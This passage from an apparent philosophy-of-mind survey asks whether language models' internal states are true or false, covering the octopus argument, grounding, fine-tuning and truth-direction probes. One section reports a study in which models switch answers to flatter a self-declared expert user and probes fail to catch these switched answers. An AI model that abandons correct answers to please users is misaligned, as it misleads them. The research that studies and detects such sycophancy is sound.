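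Robert Cummins argued in 1996 that representations of this kind are accurate to some degree. In his theory, a representation's content is every structure isomorphic to it, whether or not any system uses the match. He could accept that the three activities represent both the years and the heights because he separated content from target, the thing a representation is supposed to represent on a particular occasion. The activities are perfectly accurate if the target is the order of the events, but not if it is the spacing. Cummins opposed making content depend on use because he thought this would make it too hard to explain how a system can use a representation wrongly. But something about the network still has to make the years the target rather than the heights, and how it uses the states is a natural candidate.

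Paul Churchland went further, most fully in his 2012 book *Plato's Camera*. He thought that training shapes a network's activation space into a lasting map of some domain, such as colours or faces. The activation vector on a given occasion is like the "you are here" arrow on a park map. On this view, truth belongs to sentences, which only people use and have used only recently. Animals and infants also represent the world, so what matters most is how well their maps fit it. The view suits networks because it doesn't require their states to have the structure of sentences. Churchland also proposed comparing networks with different numbers of units by checking whether the distances between points are in the same proportions.

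Permutations are also a problem for fit. The circle of months fits the year equally well if we rotate it by one month, so that January's vector stands for February, February's for March and so on, or if we reverse its direction. On a perfect circle, 24 assignments of vectors to months preserve every distance, and none of them relies on the artificial relations that Lewis excluded. A larger map would help us choose between them, since "ski" is closer to the winter months, but only if something already links "ski" to skiing. So we need to know which point stands for which thing before we can say how well a map fits.

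Once the points on a map have been assigned to places, however, the map has truth conditions. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi gave such an account of ordinary maps in 1999. Suppose one dot stands for Paris, a lower dot stands for Lyon, and "lower on the page" means "further south". The arrangement of the dots is then true if and only if Lyon is south of Paris. If the map is meant to mark every lake above a certain size, a blank area is also true or false, depending on whether there is such a lake there. So accuracy need not replace truth as a standard for maps. A map that puts Lyon 50 kilometres from its true position still correctly shows that Lyon is south of Paris and in France, although it gives the wrong coordinates.

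Churchland could object that nothing settles how precise the content is, for example whether a map represents Lyon as being at an exact point or only within 100 kilometres of it. In a network, later processing may settle this. If later layers use a city's position only to choose between countries, a small error does not affect the result, and there is little reason to say that the state represents exact coordinates. If they use the position to calculate distances, the same error would matter.

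Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, combine truth and accuracy in one formal account. They compare two ways of classifying things, which in a network could be whether a city's vector lies on a certain side of a boundary and whether the city is in Asia. The match is complete if, for every city c,

the vector for c is on that side if and only if c is in Asia.

The information counts as true when the match is complete, and as accurate to a degree when the match is only partial. Requiring a complete match would be too strict for individual states. If the vector for Cairo were on the wrong side, the match would be incomplete, but the vector for Tokyo would still represent Tokyo correctly. It seems better to assess each vector separately and treat the overall degree of match as a summary of how many vectors are true.

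This also makes it easier to identify what could be true in a network. The points for Paris and Lyon appear together on a printed map, but a model that has just read "Lyon" may have only Lyon's vector active. The whole map exists only in the weights. The active vector can still be true or false because its position places Lyon somewhere, but only if it stands for the city and not for the word "Lyon", which has nearly the same position because of the words that appear near it in text.

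## Whether states learned from text are about the world

Suppose a language model reads "The city of Paris is in France" and forms a state that affects its later answers. That state could be true because Paris is in France, or because people who write "Paris is in" usually go on to write "France". If the border moved so that Paris was no longer in France, but people kept writing the same thing, a state about the city would become false, while a state about the words would stay true.

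Training does not distinguish between matching the text and matching the world. In the main stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Apart from the random starting values and the engineers' design choices, the final weights depend only on the text. A different world that contained the same documents would have produced the same network. Because people are mostly right about where Paris is, a state that matches what they write about its location will usually match the world too.

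The two come apart when the text is wrong. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, since the wall is only a few metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. Yet the claim was in print decades before anyone went to the Moon, and people still repeat it. Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 passages that take a side, 700 for the claim and 300 against, and nothing else in a passage indicates which side its writer will take. If the model gives the claim a probability of p, its average loss is

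L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

Suppose people write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon in 70% of the training texts on the question, and deny it in the rest. If a model gives the claim probability p, its average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave the claim a probability of 0.1 would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be about 1.64. Training therefore favours a state that leads the model to output the claim more often than not. That state is false if it means that the wall is visible from the Moon, but true if it means that people usually write this.

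### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment against the idea that a system can get meaning from text alone. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it with some changes. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, using only those patterns. Even if its replies fool them, the octopus seems to mean nothing by the signal for "coconut".

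Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

- **Input.** The octopus receives only bare signals, which differ from one another and arrive in a certain order.
- **Meaning.** A signal, or a state inside the octopus, has a meaning of its own only if it bears the right relation to something outside the signals, such as a coconut or a speaker's intention.
- **Information.** Patterns among the signals can't connect the octopus's states with coconuts.
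- **Task.** What the octopus is trying to do can't connect them either, because its replies succeed as long as they fit the patterns.
- **Likeness.** A language model is in the same position as the octopus.

A model's states and outputs therefore mean nothing until a human interprets them. The Paris state would then be neither true nor false by itself.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that Bender and Koller were thinking mainly of intentions to communicate when they described meaning as a relation to something outside language. Such intentions matter to whether the octopus has told the castaways anything, but they matter less for internal states, since a frog's visual state can be false even though the frog isn't communicating. For internal states, the important part of the Meaning premise is the relation to things outside language, such as coconuts.

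In the original story, the octopus eventually fails, for instance when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière let it succeed, because current models often give plausible answers to such questions. This makes the comparison with language models fairer but also makes the Task premise harder to believe. An octopus that reliably gives good advice about catapults has probably learned something about how ropes, branches and coconuts behave.

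### What other people's words carry

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the Information premise. The people who wrote the training text had seen coconuts, or had heard about them from people who had, and this affected what they wrote. Even word order can reflect the world. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and writers tend to put words for closely related things next to each other. A model's states are therefore causally connected to the world through the people who wrote the text.

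People rely on such chains too. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. They have at least seen other metals, though, whereas a language model trained only on text, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, has no direct contact with anything but text.

Rhee writes out the chain. The world affects what people do, what they do affects their language, their language makes up the training text, and the text shapes the weights, which in turn produce the activations and the output. A critic could point out that once we know the text, a model's state reveals nothing more about the world. In the notation of mutual information,

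I(W; h | T) = 0,

where W is some fact about the world, h is the state and T is the training text together with the prompt. But something similar is true of sight. What a person sees depends on the scene only through the light that reaches the eyes, and nobody concludes that people see only the light. The existence of a link in the middle doesn't make the state about that link.

The links do matter for accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths. For example, text about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon carries much more information about what people believe than about what can be seen from there.

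So the Information premise is false, but we still can't conclude from this what the states are about. The states carry information about both the city and the word "Paris" because they depend on both.

### Inherited reference

A different reply denies the Input premise. Rhee reports that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a language model receives words with a history, not bare strings. On this view, which draws on Saul Kripke's account of names, "Paris" refers to Paris because of how a community has used the word, so a speaker can refer to the city without having seen it or knowing enough to tell it from Lyon. A child who overhears the name and asks "Where is Paris?" is already asking about Paris. If a model picks up the word from the same community, the model's use of it could refer to the same city.

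Grindrod (2024) makes a similar comparison in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. A model interacts with the world only through earlier language use, but people often have no better connection with the things they talk about.

This reply appeals to history, which can settle which point on the circle of months stands for January. Shared structure can't, because the circle looks the same after a rotation. History also matters when two networks are identical. Suppose the inhabitants of a distant planet have their own city called Paris and happen to have written exactly the same documents as people on Earth. A network trained there could have the same weights as one trained here, but its states would be about the other Paris.

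However, Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from, and it is doubtful that a network intends anything. Rhee describes a version by Steffen Koch (2025) that relies instead on a mechanism that preserves what names and some related terms refer to as they pass from the training text to the model's output.

A bigger difficulty is that the theory of inherited reference is about words. If a photocopier reproduces a page that mentions Paris, the word on the copy still refers to the city, but nobody would attribute a thought about Paris to the pattern of charge on the machine's drum. A network's vectors are more like that pattern than like the printed word, because no community has ever used them to refer to anything. They differ from the pattern because the network uses them to compute what to write next. Inherited reference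 seems to explain why a model's sentence can be about Paris. Extending that explanation to the vector requires a further account of how the network uses it, which again raises the question of what the network's task involves.

### Text tasks that depend on the world

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends something like the Task premise. Developers train models to predict tokens at every stage of training. Even when they later train a model to answer questions, it is still learning which tokens should follow which. The paper concludes that if a model has implicit beliefs at all, they are about statistical correlations between tokens.

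What training rewards does not settle what the resulting states are about, because a state can contribute to one result by being about something else. Natural selection rewards animals only for leaving offspring, but on the main theories, the state that makes a frog snap at a fly is about a fly, food, or a small dark thing, not about offspring.

Iwan Williams develops the possibility that states learned from text can represent the world in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. He worries that the states of language models might have only shallow contents about language, a difficulty he calls text-boundedness. On his account, a state represents the world if the model exploits the state's match with the world, and he argues that this could happen even when the model's task is to predict text.

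Suppose a travel diary describes a fast train that leaves Paris, heads south-east without stopping and arrives two hours later in a large city. The next word is probably "Lyon". The model may never have read a similar sentence. If it gets the word right by using states that match the positions of the two cities, that match explains its success, because the traveller's route depended on where Lyon is. This is true even though the model's output is a word, since a human navigator might also have to give every answer in words.

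Williams presents this as a real empirical possibility, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The experiments on places and dates show that models use positions in activation space, but few of them test whether those positions match geography better than they match word statistics. The diary also depends on its writer being truthful. In the passages about the Great Wall, a state that matched the world would have made the model's predictions worse.

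### Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions

The octopus argument draws on an older puzzle, the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up one sign after another without ever learning what any of them stands for. Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this connects one internal representation to another and does not explain how the sensory one comes to be about anything.

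They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links between words, links to sensory states, links to a database and agreement between speakers. Only what they call referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, would solve Harnad's problem. An internal state has it if it meets two conditions:

1. The state stands in a suitable causal-informational relation to something in the world.
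2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information, so that carrying it is now the state's function.

States learned from text are causally connected to the world through other people's words, which meets the causal condition. The selection condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, and that some of these concern the world.

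Their main argument is about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges choose whichever of two answers contains more truth and less falsehood. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the chosen ones more likely. States that help the model give true answers survive this process because of the information they carry, so they acquire the function of carrying it. A model can have states with this function even if it is not very accurate.

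They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. People can express the same fact in many ways, so keeping track of the fact can be more efficient for a model than memorising the sentences. Othello-GPT seems to keep track of its board in this way. But a board game has a few definite rules, and they expect the argument to apply only in limited areas.

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content, when most of what makes models impressive comes from earlier training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since simple organisms have states with content and a system could produce impressive text without having such states. Their reply answers the objection as Grindrod puts it.

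They also accept a more counterintuitive consequence, similar to the one about the chance copy of Othello-GPT. If training on text prediction alone happened to give a model the same weights as a fine-tuned model, some states in the fine-tuned model would represent the world, but the identical states in the other model would not.

### Facts or human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument but concludes that current models face serious difficulties with the selection condition. According to the paper, when a model has learned only to predict text, its activation vectors represent statistics about which words tend to occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of a model's answers.

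The mathematics of fine-tuning gives this challenge some support. In direct preference optimisation, the method in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the loss for one pair of answers is

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] ),

where a is the answer that the judge preferred and b the other one, π gives their probabilities in the model during training, π₀ gives their probabilities in the model before fine-tuning, β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as a becomes more likely and b less likely. If a judge thinks that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a is the false answer, and training pushes the model towards it just as hard as it would towards a true one.

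Suppose judges compare answers to 100 questions and are wrong about five of them. A model that tracked their beliefs would please them every time, five more times than one that tracked the facts perfectly. This difference would tend to make training select for states about beliefs. But if the five mistakes have nothing in common, the model would have to learn each one separately, and tracking the facts may be a simpler way to do nearly as well. Popular mistakes are easier to learn because they already appear in the model's training text.

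Text prediction may also produce states about people, so "co-occurrence statistics" seems too narrow a description of the earlier stage. In the 1,000-passage example, the lowest possible loss was 0.61 because nothing indicated which side a writer would take. If the rest of each passage made this clear, for instance because astronomers corrected the claim and travel brochures repeated it, a model that tracked the kind of writer could bring the loss close to zero. Such a state would be about the source of the text, which is part of the world, though not the part the sentence mentions.

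The challenge is less convincing as a general rule. A physics student learns about quarks from a textbook and is marked by a teacher according to what the teacher believes, but the student's beliefs are still about quarks. If the textbook and the teacher are wrong, the student is wrong too, and nobody would say that the student has a true belief about the teacher. Learning from approval therefore doesn't prevent a state from being about the world. A defender of the challenge can reply that the student had thoughts about the world before the course, while a language model had none before it was trained on approval. That is a fair reply, but the dispute then depends on what text prediction had already produced, where the evidence is least clear.

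In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant considers what the model as a whole represents, as one might with a scientific model. He concludes that it represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers construct, not the world directly, and that people use it mostly to generate fictitious members of that class. Even if he is right about the whole model, some of its internal states could still represent the world.

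### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks that even human reference is too complex to treat as a single link between a word and an object that is either present or absent. Someone who hears "Paris" may think of the capital of France, the Louvre, a childhood trip or the attacks of 2015, and no two people have the same associations. People can still talk about the same city because they can recognise it under other descriptions, distinguish it from Paris in Texas and accept corrections. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and connections a referential profile. Human profiles include perception and memory, which a language model lacks. But the text it learned from contains traces of many people's profiles, so it can have some, but not all, of what makes up human reference.

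Rhee also explains how a network could select the right part of a profile. The model's score for a possible next token v is

z(v) = ⟨h, e(v)⟩ + b(v),

where h is the vector at the last position, e(v) is an output vector that belongs to the token, the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products, and b(v) is a constant. To take an invented example, let e be (1, 0.5) for "France" and (−0.5, 1) for "Texas", with both constants zero. After "Paris is the capital of", h might be (2, 1). The scores are then 2.5 for "France" and 0 for "Texas", and if these were the only candidates, "France" would get a probability of 0.92. After "She left Dallas for Paris, a small city in", h might be (0, 2). The scores are now 1 and 2, and "Texas" gets 0.73.

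Training raises the correct token's score and lowers all the others, so the model learns each use of "Paris" in contrast with the rest. Rhee suggests that many hallucinations occur because a context activates the wrong profile, as when a model gives one person's biography to another with the same name.

The proposal describes the middle of the chain better than its rivals do, but it doesn't determine which object a profile is about, and a correspondence theorist needs to know that to say which of the profile's associations are true. A profile contains false associations as well as true ones. The profile of the Great Wall, for example, includes both the claim that the wall is visible from the Moon and the habit of correcting that claim. Since some associations don't fit the object, they can't determine which object it is, but the history of the name can. Profiles therefore seem to work best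 in combination with inherited reference, where history determines the object and the profile determines how well the network can deal with it.

They also allow for intermediate cases. If a model has completely mixed up two people called John Smith, its state may be partly about each. If only one of them was a doctor, the model's state for "John Smith was a doctor" would then have no definite truth value.

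### Whether the Great Wall state is true

The table applies each view to the state that leads a model to agree that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

| View | What the state is about | True or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus argument | Nothing, until someone interprets it | Neither |
| *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* | At most, which tokens follow which | True, if the claim is common in the text |
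| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, before fine-tuning | Which words occur together | True, if they do |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after fine-tuning | What people believe | True if they share the mistake, otherwise false |
| Inherited reference, extended to states | The wall and the Moon | False |
| Iwan Williams | Whatever match explains the model's success | False if that is a match with the world |
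| Coelho Mollo and Millière, after fine-tuning for accuracy | The wall and the Moon | False |
| Rhee | The wall and the Moon, in a derivative way | False |

The model probably doesn't have a separate, unstructured state for the sentence about the wall and the Moon. It more likely combines states for the wall, for the Moon and for being visible from somewhere, and it uses each of them for thousands of other sentences, most of which are true. If those uses make the component states about the wall and the Moon, the combined state is about them too, and it is false. Similarly, if a cartographer copies a nonexistent island from an older map, the new map is wrong about the sea even though it matches the older map. The calculation at the start therefore need not favour the views on which the state is true, even though training rewarded the model for agreeing with the text.

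Researchers could test this much as they tested the edit to the Eiffel Tower's location. They would change the state and check whether the change affects more than the familiar sentence. For instance, it might also alter the model's advice to an astronaut about what to photograph.

### Images, tools and robots

The Likeness premise is less plausible than it once was, because many current models take in images, search the web, run programs and control machines. If the octopus had a camera and a robot on the island, it would be a much less persuasive example of a creature with no connection to coconuts.

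An image is not form in Bender and Koller's sense, even though a defender of the argument could say that it is just another grid of numbers. Their notion of form covers the ways people write, print and speak a language, and a photograph of a coconut is not a piece of language. The photograph also depends on the coconut in a way that doesn't pass through anyone's beliefs. A photograph of the Earth from the Moon would not show the Great Wall even if the photographer expected to see it.

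Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model doesn't need them if fine-tuning on text can ground its states, and having them isn't enough because an input has to play a part in the right kind of training. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match pictures with their captions. Its states are connected with the world through the cameras and the people who wrote the captions, but its training rewarded only correct matching, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of representing anything further. SayCan, a 2022 system, used a language model to break down instructions into steps for a robot. The developers did not train the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states represented.

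The case is different when success in the world shapes a model's internal states. In a Brains Blog post revisiting their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from combinations of images, language, the robot's own position and its movements. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that work. By this standard, if a model's weights stay fixed while it controls a robot, its states gain no lasting new function, however well it performs, although Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model may pick up temporary functions from its prompt. If a model learned to control a simulated robot, any functions its states acquired would primarily concern the objects in the simulation, much as Othello-GPT's states concern its board.

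Tools matter more than cameras to the view that fine-tuning turns states towards human beliefs. If training rewards a model when its code passes a test, or when a robot's gripper closes on a cup, the reward depends on whether the code works or the cup is there, not on a rater's opinion. Tools also matter more to Iwan Williams's account, because matching the world plainly contributes to success in these tasks. Cameras and tools make the least difference to inherited reference. A model that gains the ability to recognise the Eiffel Tower in a photograph still refers to the same tower, though on Rhee's account its profile has gained a route that people have always had.

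Tools also make it harder to identify the vehicle, the thing that bears the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the underlying model, a planning component, or the whole system of model, memory and tools over time. If a model looks up the Great Wall and saves an astronaut's report in a file, the correct claim may be in the file while the old mistake is still in the weights.

For many facts, though, better senses would make little difference. A camera in Paris can record streets and a river, but not that they are in France. They are in France because of laws, treaties and the behaviour of officials, much of which exists in writing. A model that learned about the border from documents learned about it in much the same way as most people do.

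## Whether language models mark sentences as true

When a model processes the sentence "The city of Paris is in Peru", it may form a state with the content that Paris is in Peru. That state is false, but the model need not be mistaken, because it may also register that the sentence is false. A state's being true is therefore different from the model representing a sentence as true. Othello-GPT's record of a square and the frog's visual state can both be true without anything being marked as true.

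Research on truth directions examines whether models mark sentences as true or false. A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which activations for true and false sentences separate. If a model uses the position along such a direction as a label, the label can be right or wrong. For example, a model would be right to label "Paris is in Peru" as false and wrong to label "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" as true. A correspondence theorist can say that a label is true if the sentence has the truth value the label gives it. The sentence's truth value in turn depends on facts such as where Paris is or how wide the wall is.

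The label could also be an attitude to the content, like Russell's yes-feeling and no-feeling, rather than additional content. The model is right or wrong in the same cases on both readings, so a probe can't show which reading is correct.

A model without a truth direction could still have true states. But accurate labels across many subjects would be indirect evidence of such states, because the model would have to determine what each sentence claims before labeling it.

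### Reading the label

A truth probe is usually a logistic classifier. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train at every layer, the probability that a sentence is true is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector at the end of the sentence, μ is the average of h over the training sentences, and the dot is the same sum of products used to read a feature. The truth direction is w, the list of weights that the probe learns from labelled sentences.

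Suppose a layer has two units and μ is (0, 0). "Paris is in France" produces the vector (1, 2), and "Paris is in Peru" produces (−1, −2). With w = (0.4, 0.8), the first sentence gets 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, so p is 0.88. The second gets −2, so p is 0.12.

Separating two groups of sentences in this way is not enough to show that the model has anything like a belief about them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like label, and a model can meet each of them to varying degrees.

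- **Accuracy.** The label is usually right on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence.** Labels fit together logically, extend to combinations such as "p and q", and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the label works for different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on the label in deciding what to write.

Accuracy doesn't have to extend to every question. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. The list leaves out Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible, because a model that can label sentences can label them wrongly.

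### Sentences containing "not"

Coherence was the first standard that proved hard to meet. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network, or probe, to tell true from false sentences by a language model's activations, and it was quite accurate. But their data included no negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein trained probes on some negated sentences, but when they added negations to a different set of common facts, accuracy still fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

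Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labelled sentences. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a probe that gave the two probabilities adding up to about 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1. This method also proved fragile when the wording changed. The consistency test is weak, because a probe that labelled every truth false and every falsehood true would pass it perfectly. Conjunctions provide a stricter test. A correct probe would label "Paris is in France and Lima is in Peru" true only if it labelled both halves true, whereas the reversed probe would label it true if it labelled either half true.

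Marks and Tegmark found directions that carried over across topics and some sentence structures, but affirmative and negated sentences about cities seemed to have different ones. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained this with two directions. A general direction separates true sentences from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-dependent direction puts true affirmative sentences on the same side as false negated ones. In the two-unit example, the first unit can correspond to the general direction and the second to the polarity-dependent one.

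| Sentence | Vector | Probe's probability of "true" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 0.88 | Yes |
| Paris is in Peru | (−1, −2) | 0.12 | Yes |
| Paris is not in Peru | (1, −2) | 0.23 | No |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 0.77 | No |

The probe was trained only on affirmative sentences, for which both units indicate truth, and it relied more on the second unit because that unit's activity varies more. A probe that read only the first unit would classify all four sentences correctly. The second unit in effect registers whether the city is in the country, as Paris is in France, even when the sentence is the false "Paris is not in France".

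Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. They tested four models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one scores 0.

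In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind from the fourth layer onwards. On negated sentences, the same probe scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of the processing. The model may first represent whether the city and the country belong together and only later incorporate "not".

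*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the same reversal in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on other affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. So for "not" and for simple conjunctions, coherence is good in the middle layers and very poor in the early ones, which means that an early-layer probe with a nearly perfect score on affirmative sentences isn't detecting a label for truth.

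### Truth and wording

A classifier can recognise some true sentences from their words alone, without using a language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats two baselines, one that always guesses the more common answer and one that classifies the text by its words.

As with Othello, Garg calculated a baseline for Marks and Tegmark's data using a classifier that saw only short runs of letters and words. It did no better than chance on most sets of sentences, but it was right 97% to 99% of the time on comparisons of numbers. A sentence that says ninety-something is larger than another number is usually true, so success on these comparisons reveals little about the model.

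Transfer from one set of sentences to another is much better evidence, because clues in the wording of number sentences are useless for translations. When Garg trained the word classifier on number comparisons and tested it on claims about Spanish and English words, it got 49% right, while the published probes got 97%. After training on affirmative and negated sentences about cities, the classifier got 50% of negated translation claims right and the probes got 96% to 99%. It is hard to see what the probes could be detecting in these cases other than something closely related to truth.

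Vicidomini controlled the wording in another way, by using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and reading the activations at the full stop. Both sentences end with the same token, so any difference there must come from information carried forward from earlier tokens. Without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and part of the apparent truth signal is just the difference between those two words.

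Accuracy also depended on what the model had learned. On 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, a single direction scored 0.938. On a larger set with many obscure facts, of which the model could produce only 32% when prompted, it scored 0.792. One would expect this drop if the model labels sentences using its own information. A probe that still separated truths from falsehoods when the model had no information about them would be more suspicious, since it would have to be using clues in the text.

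### One label or several

Uniformity is harder to assess because the results depend on how much the tasks differ. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied how many steps it takes to check a sentence.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
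| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers, less clearly |
| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late layers |

The model can check a claim about two cities by looking up each one, without really counting. With three or more cities it has to count, and the probes' scores fell. A probe trained on lists of five cities scored 0.82 on other lists of five, so the model's internal states held some of the information, but a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Similarly, probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on sums with two or three steps. Longer tasks also have longer sentences, which may explain part of the decline. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models'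 own answers, so some of the failures may be cases in which the model could not do the task and the probe had no correct label to find.

Instructions also changed the truth direction. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before the sentence and ended with "Answer:", the direction for simple facts was nearly perpendicular to the one for the bare sentence. Different ways of asking gave very similar directions and improved transfer. With these prompts, probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts, whereas probes trained on bare sentences transferred weakly. A meaningless opening such as "Green table running bright" did not have this effect. When a model has to judge a sentence, it may therefore form a different, more general label than any it forms when only reading the sentence.

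Differences between directions can be misleading, however. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). They look almost opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. But if only the first unit's activity ever varies, they classify every sentence identically. The researchers therefore weight the comparison by how much the activations vary:

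similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two probes' directions and Σ records how the activations vary together. In the example, this similarity is 1. In their experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

They tested five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. They also found directions that worked for all types and, after removing these, others that worked for only one, and they conclude that there are both general and specific truth directions.

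The fictional sentences are a problem for the view that the general direction represents correspondence to the facts, because no one actually carried a ring to Mordor. If the sentence is short for "In the story, Frodo carried the ring", it is true because of what Tolkien wrote. But the model would then have to label sentences relative to a setting, real or fictional, and what the direction represents across sentence types would be closer to "correct in this setting" than to "true of the actual world".

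The same probes failed on flattery. Ying and colleagues asked a model questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five types could barely distinguish these answers from honest ones, scoring about 0.55, although a probe trained on all the data could distinguish them. Calling the switched answers lies assumes that the model still represented its first answer as true. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and the model may have come to represent the user's answer as true, in which case the probes were correct not to mark it as false. Further training may also have separated flattery from the five types. Probes for truth scored 0.74 on flattery in the original Llama models, before developers turned them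 into chatbots, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the two chatbots.

The label is therefore only partly uniform. A single way of reading it works across many subjects when the claims are simple, but it does not work across levels of difficulty and is not reliable in conversation.

### Sentences the model cannot judge

A probe with only two labels, true and false, must assign one of them to every sentence, even "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which mentions two invented places. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that common probes often labelled such sentences true or false with high confidence. They built a probe with a third label, "neither", and tested it on 16 models with sentences about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Their probe uses every token of a sentence rather than just the last, and combines three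 classifiers, one each for true, false and neither.

The new probe was more accurate than the others and transferred better. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposite, though they would be if the two were ends of one line. The more reliable the probe, the less opposed the directions were. Evidence that a sentence is false therefore seems to differ from a lack of evidence that it is true, which counts against reading a truth direction as a simple scale of confidence.

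Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use their third label, "neither", when the model's information doesn't sufficiently support either a sentence or its negation. The label therefore describes ignorance rather than a lack of truth value. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is presumably true or false, though nobody can say which. Since their "neither" sentences all contain invented names, the label could also mean "unfamiliar word". They acknowledge that the invented names are only a stand-in for what a model doesn't know. Still, any account of how a model marks truth has to allow for sentences that the model doesn't mark at all.

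### Whether models use the label

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the truth direction by asking it whether a sentence was true and changing its activations along that direction, which shifted the answer. This shows that the direction affects answers to questions about truth, but a belief should also affect answers to other questions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers pushed its internal state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper.

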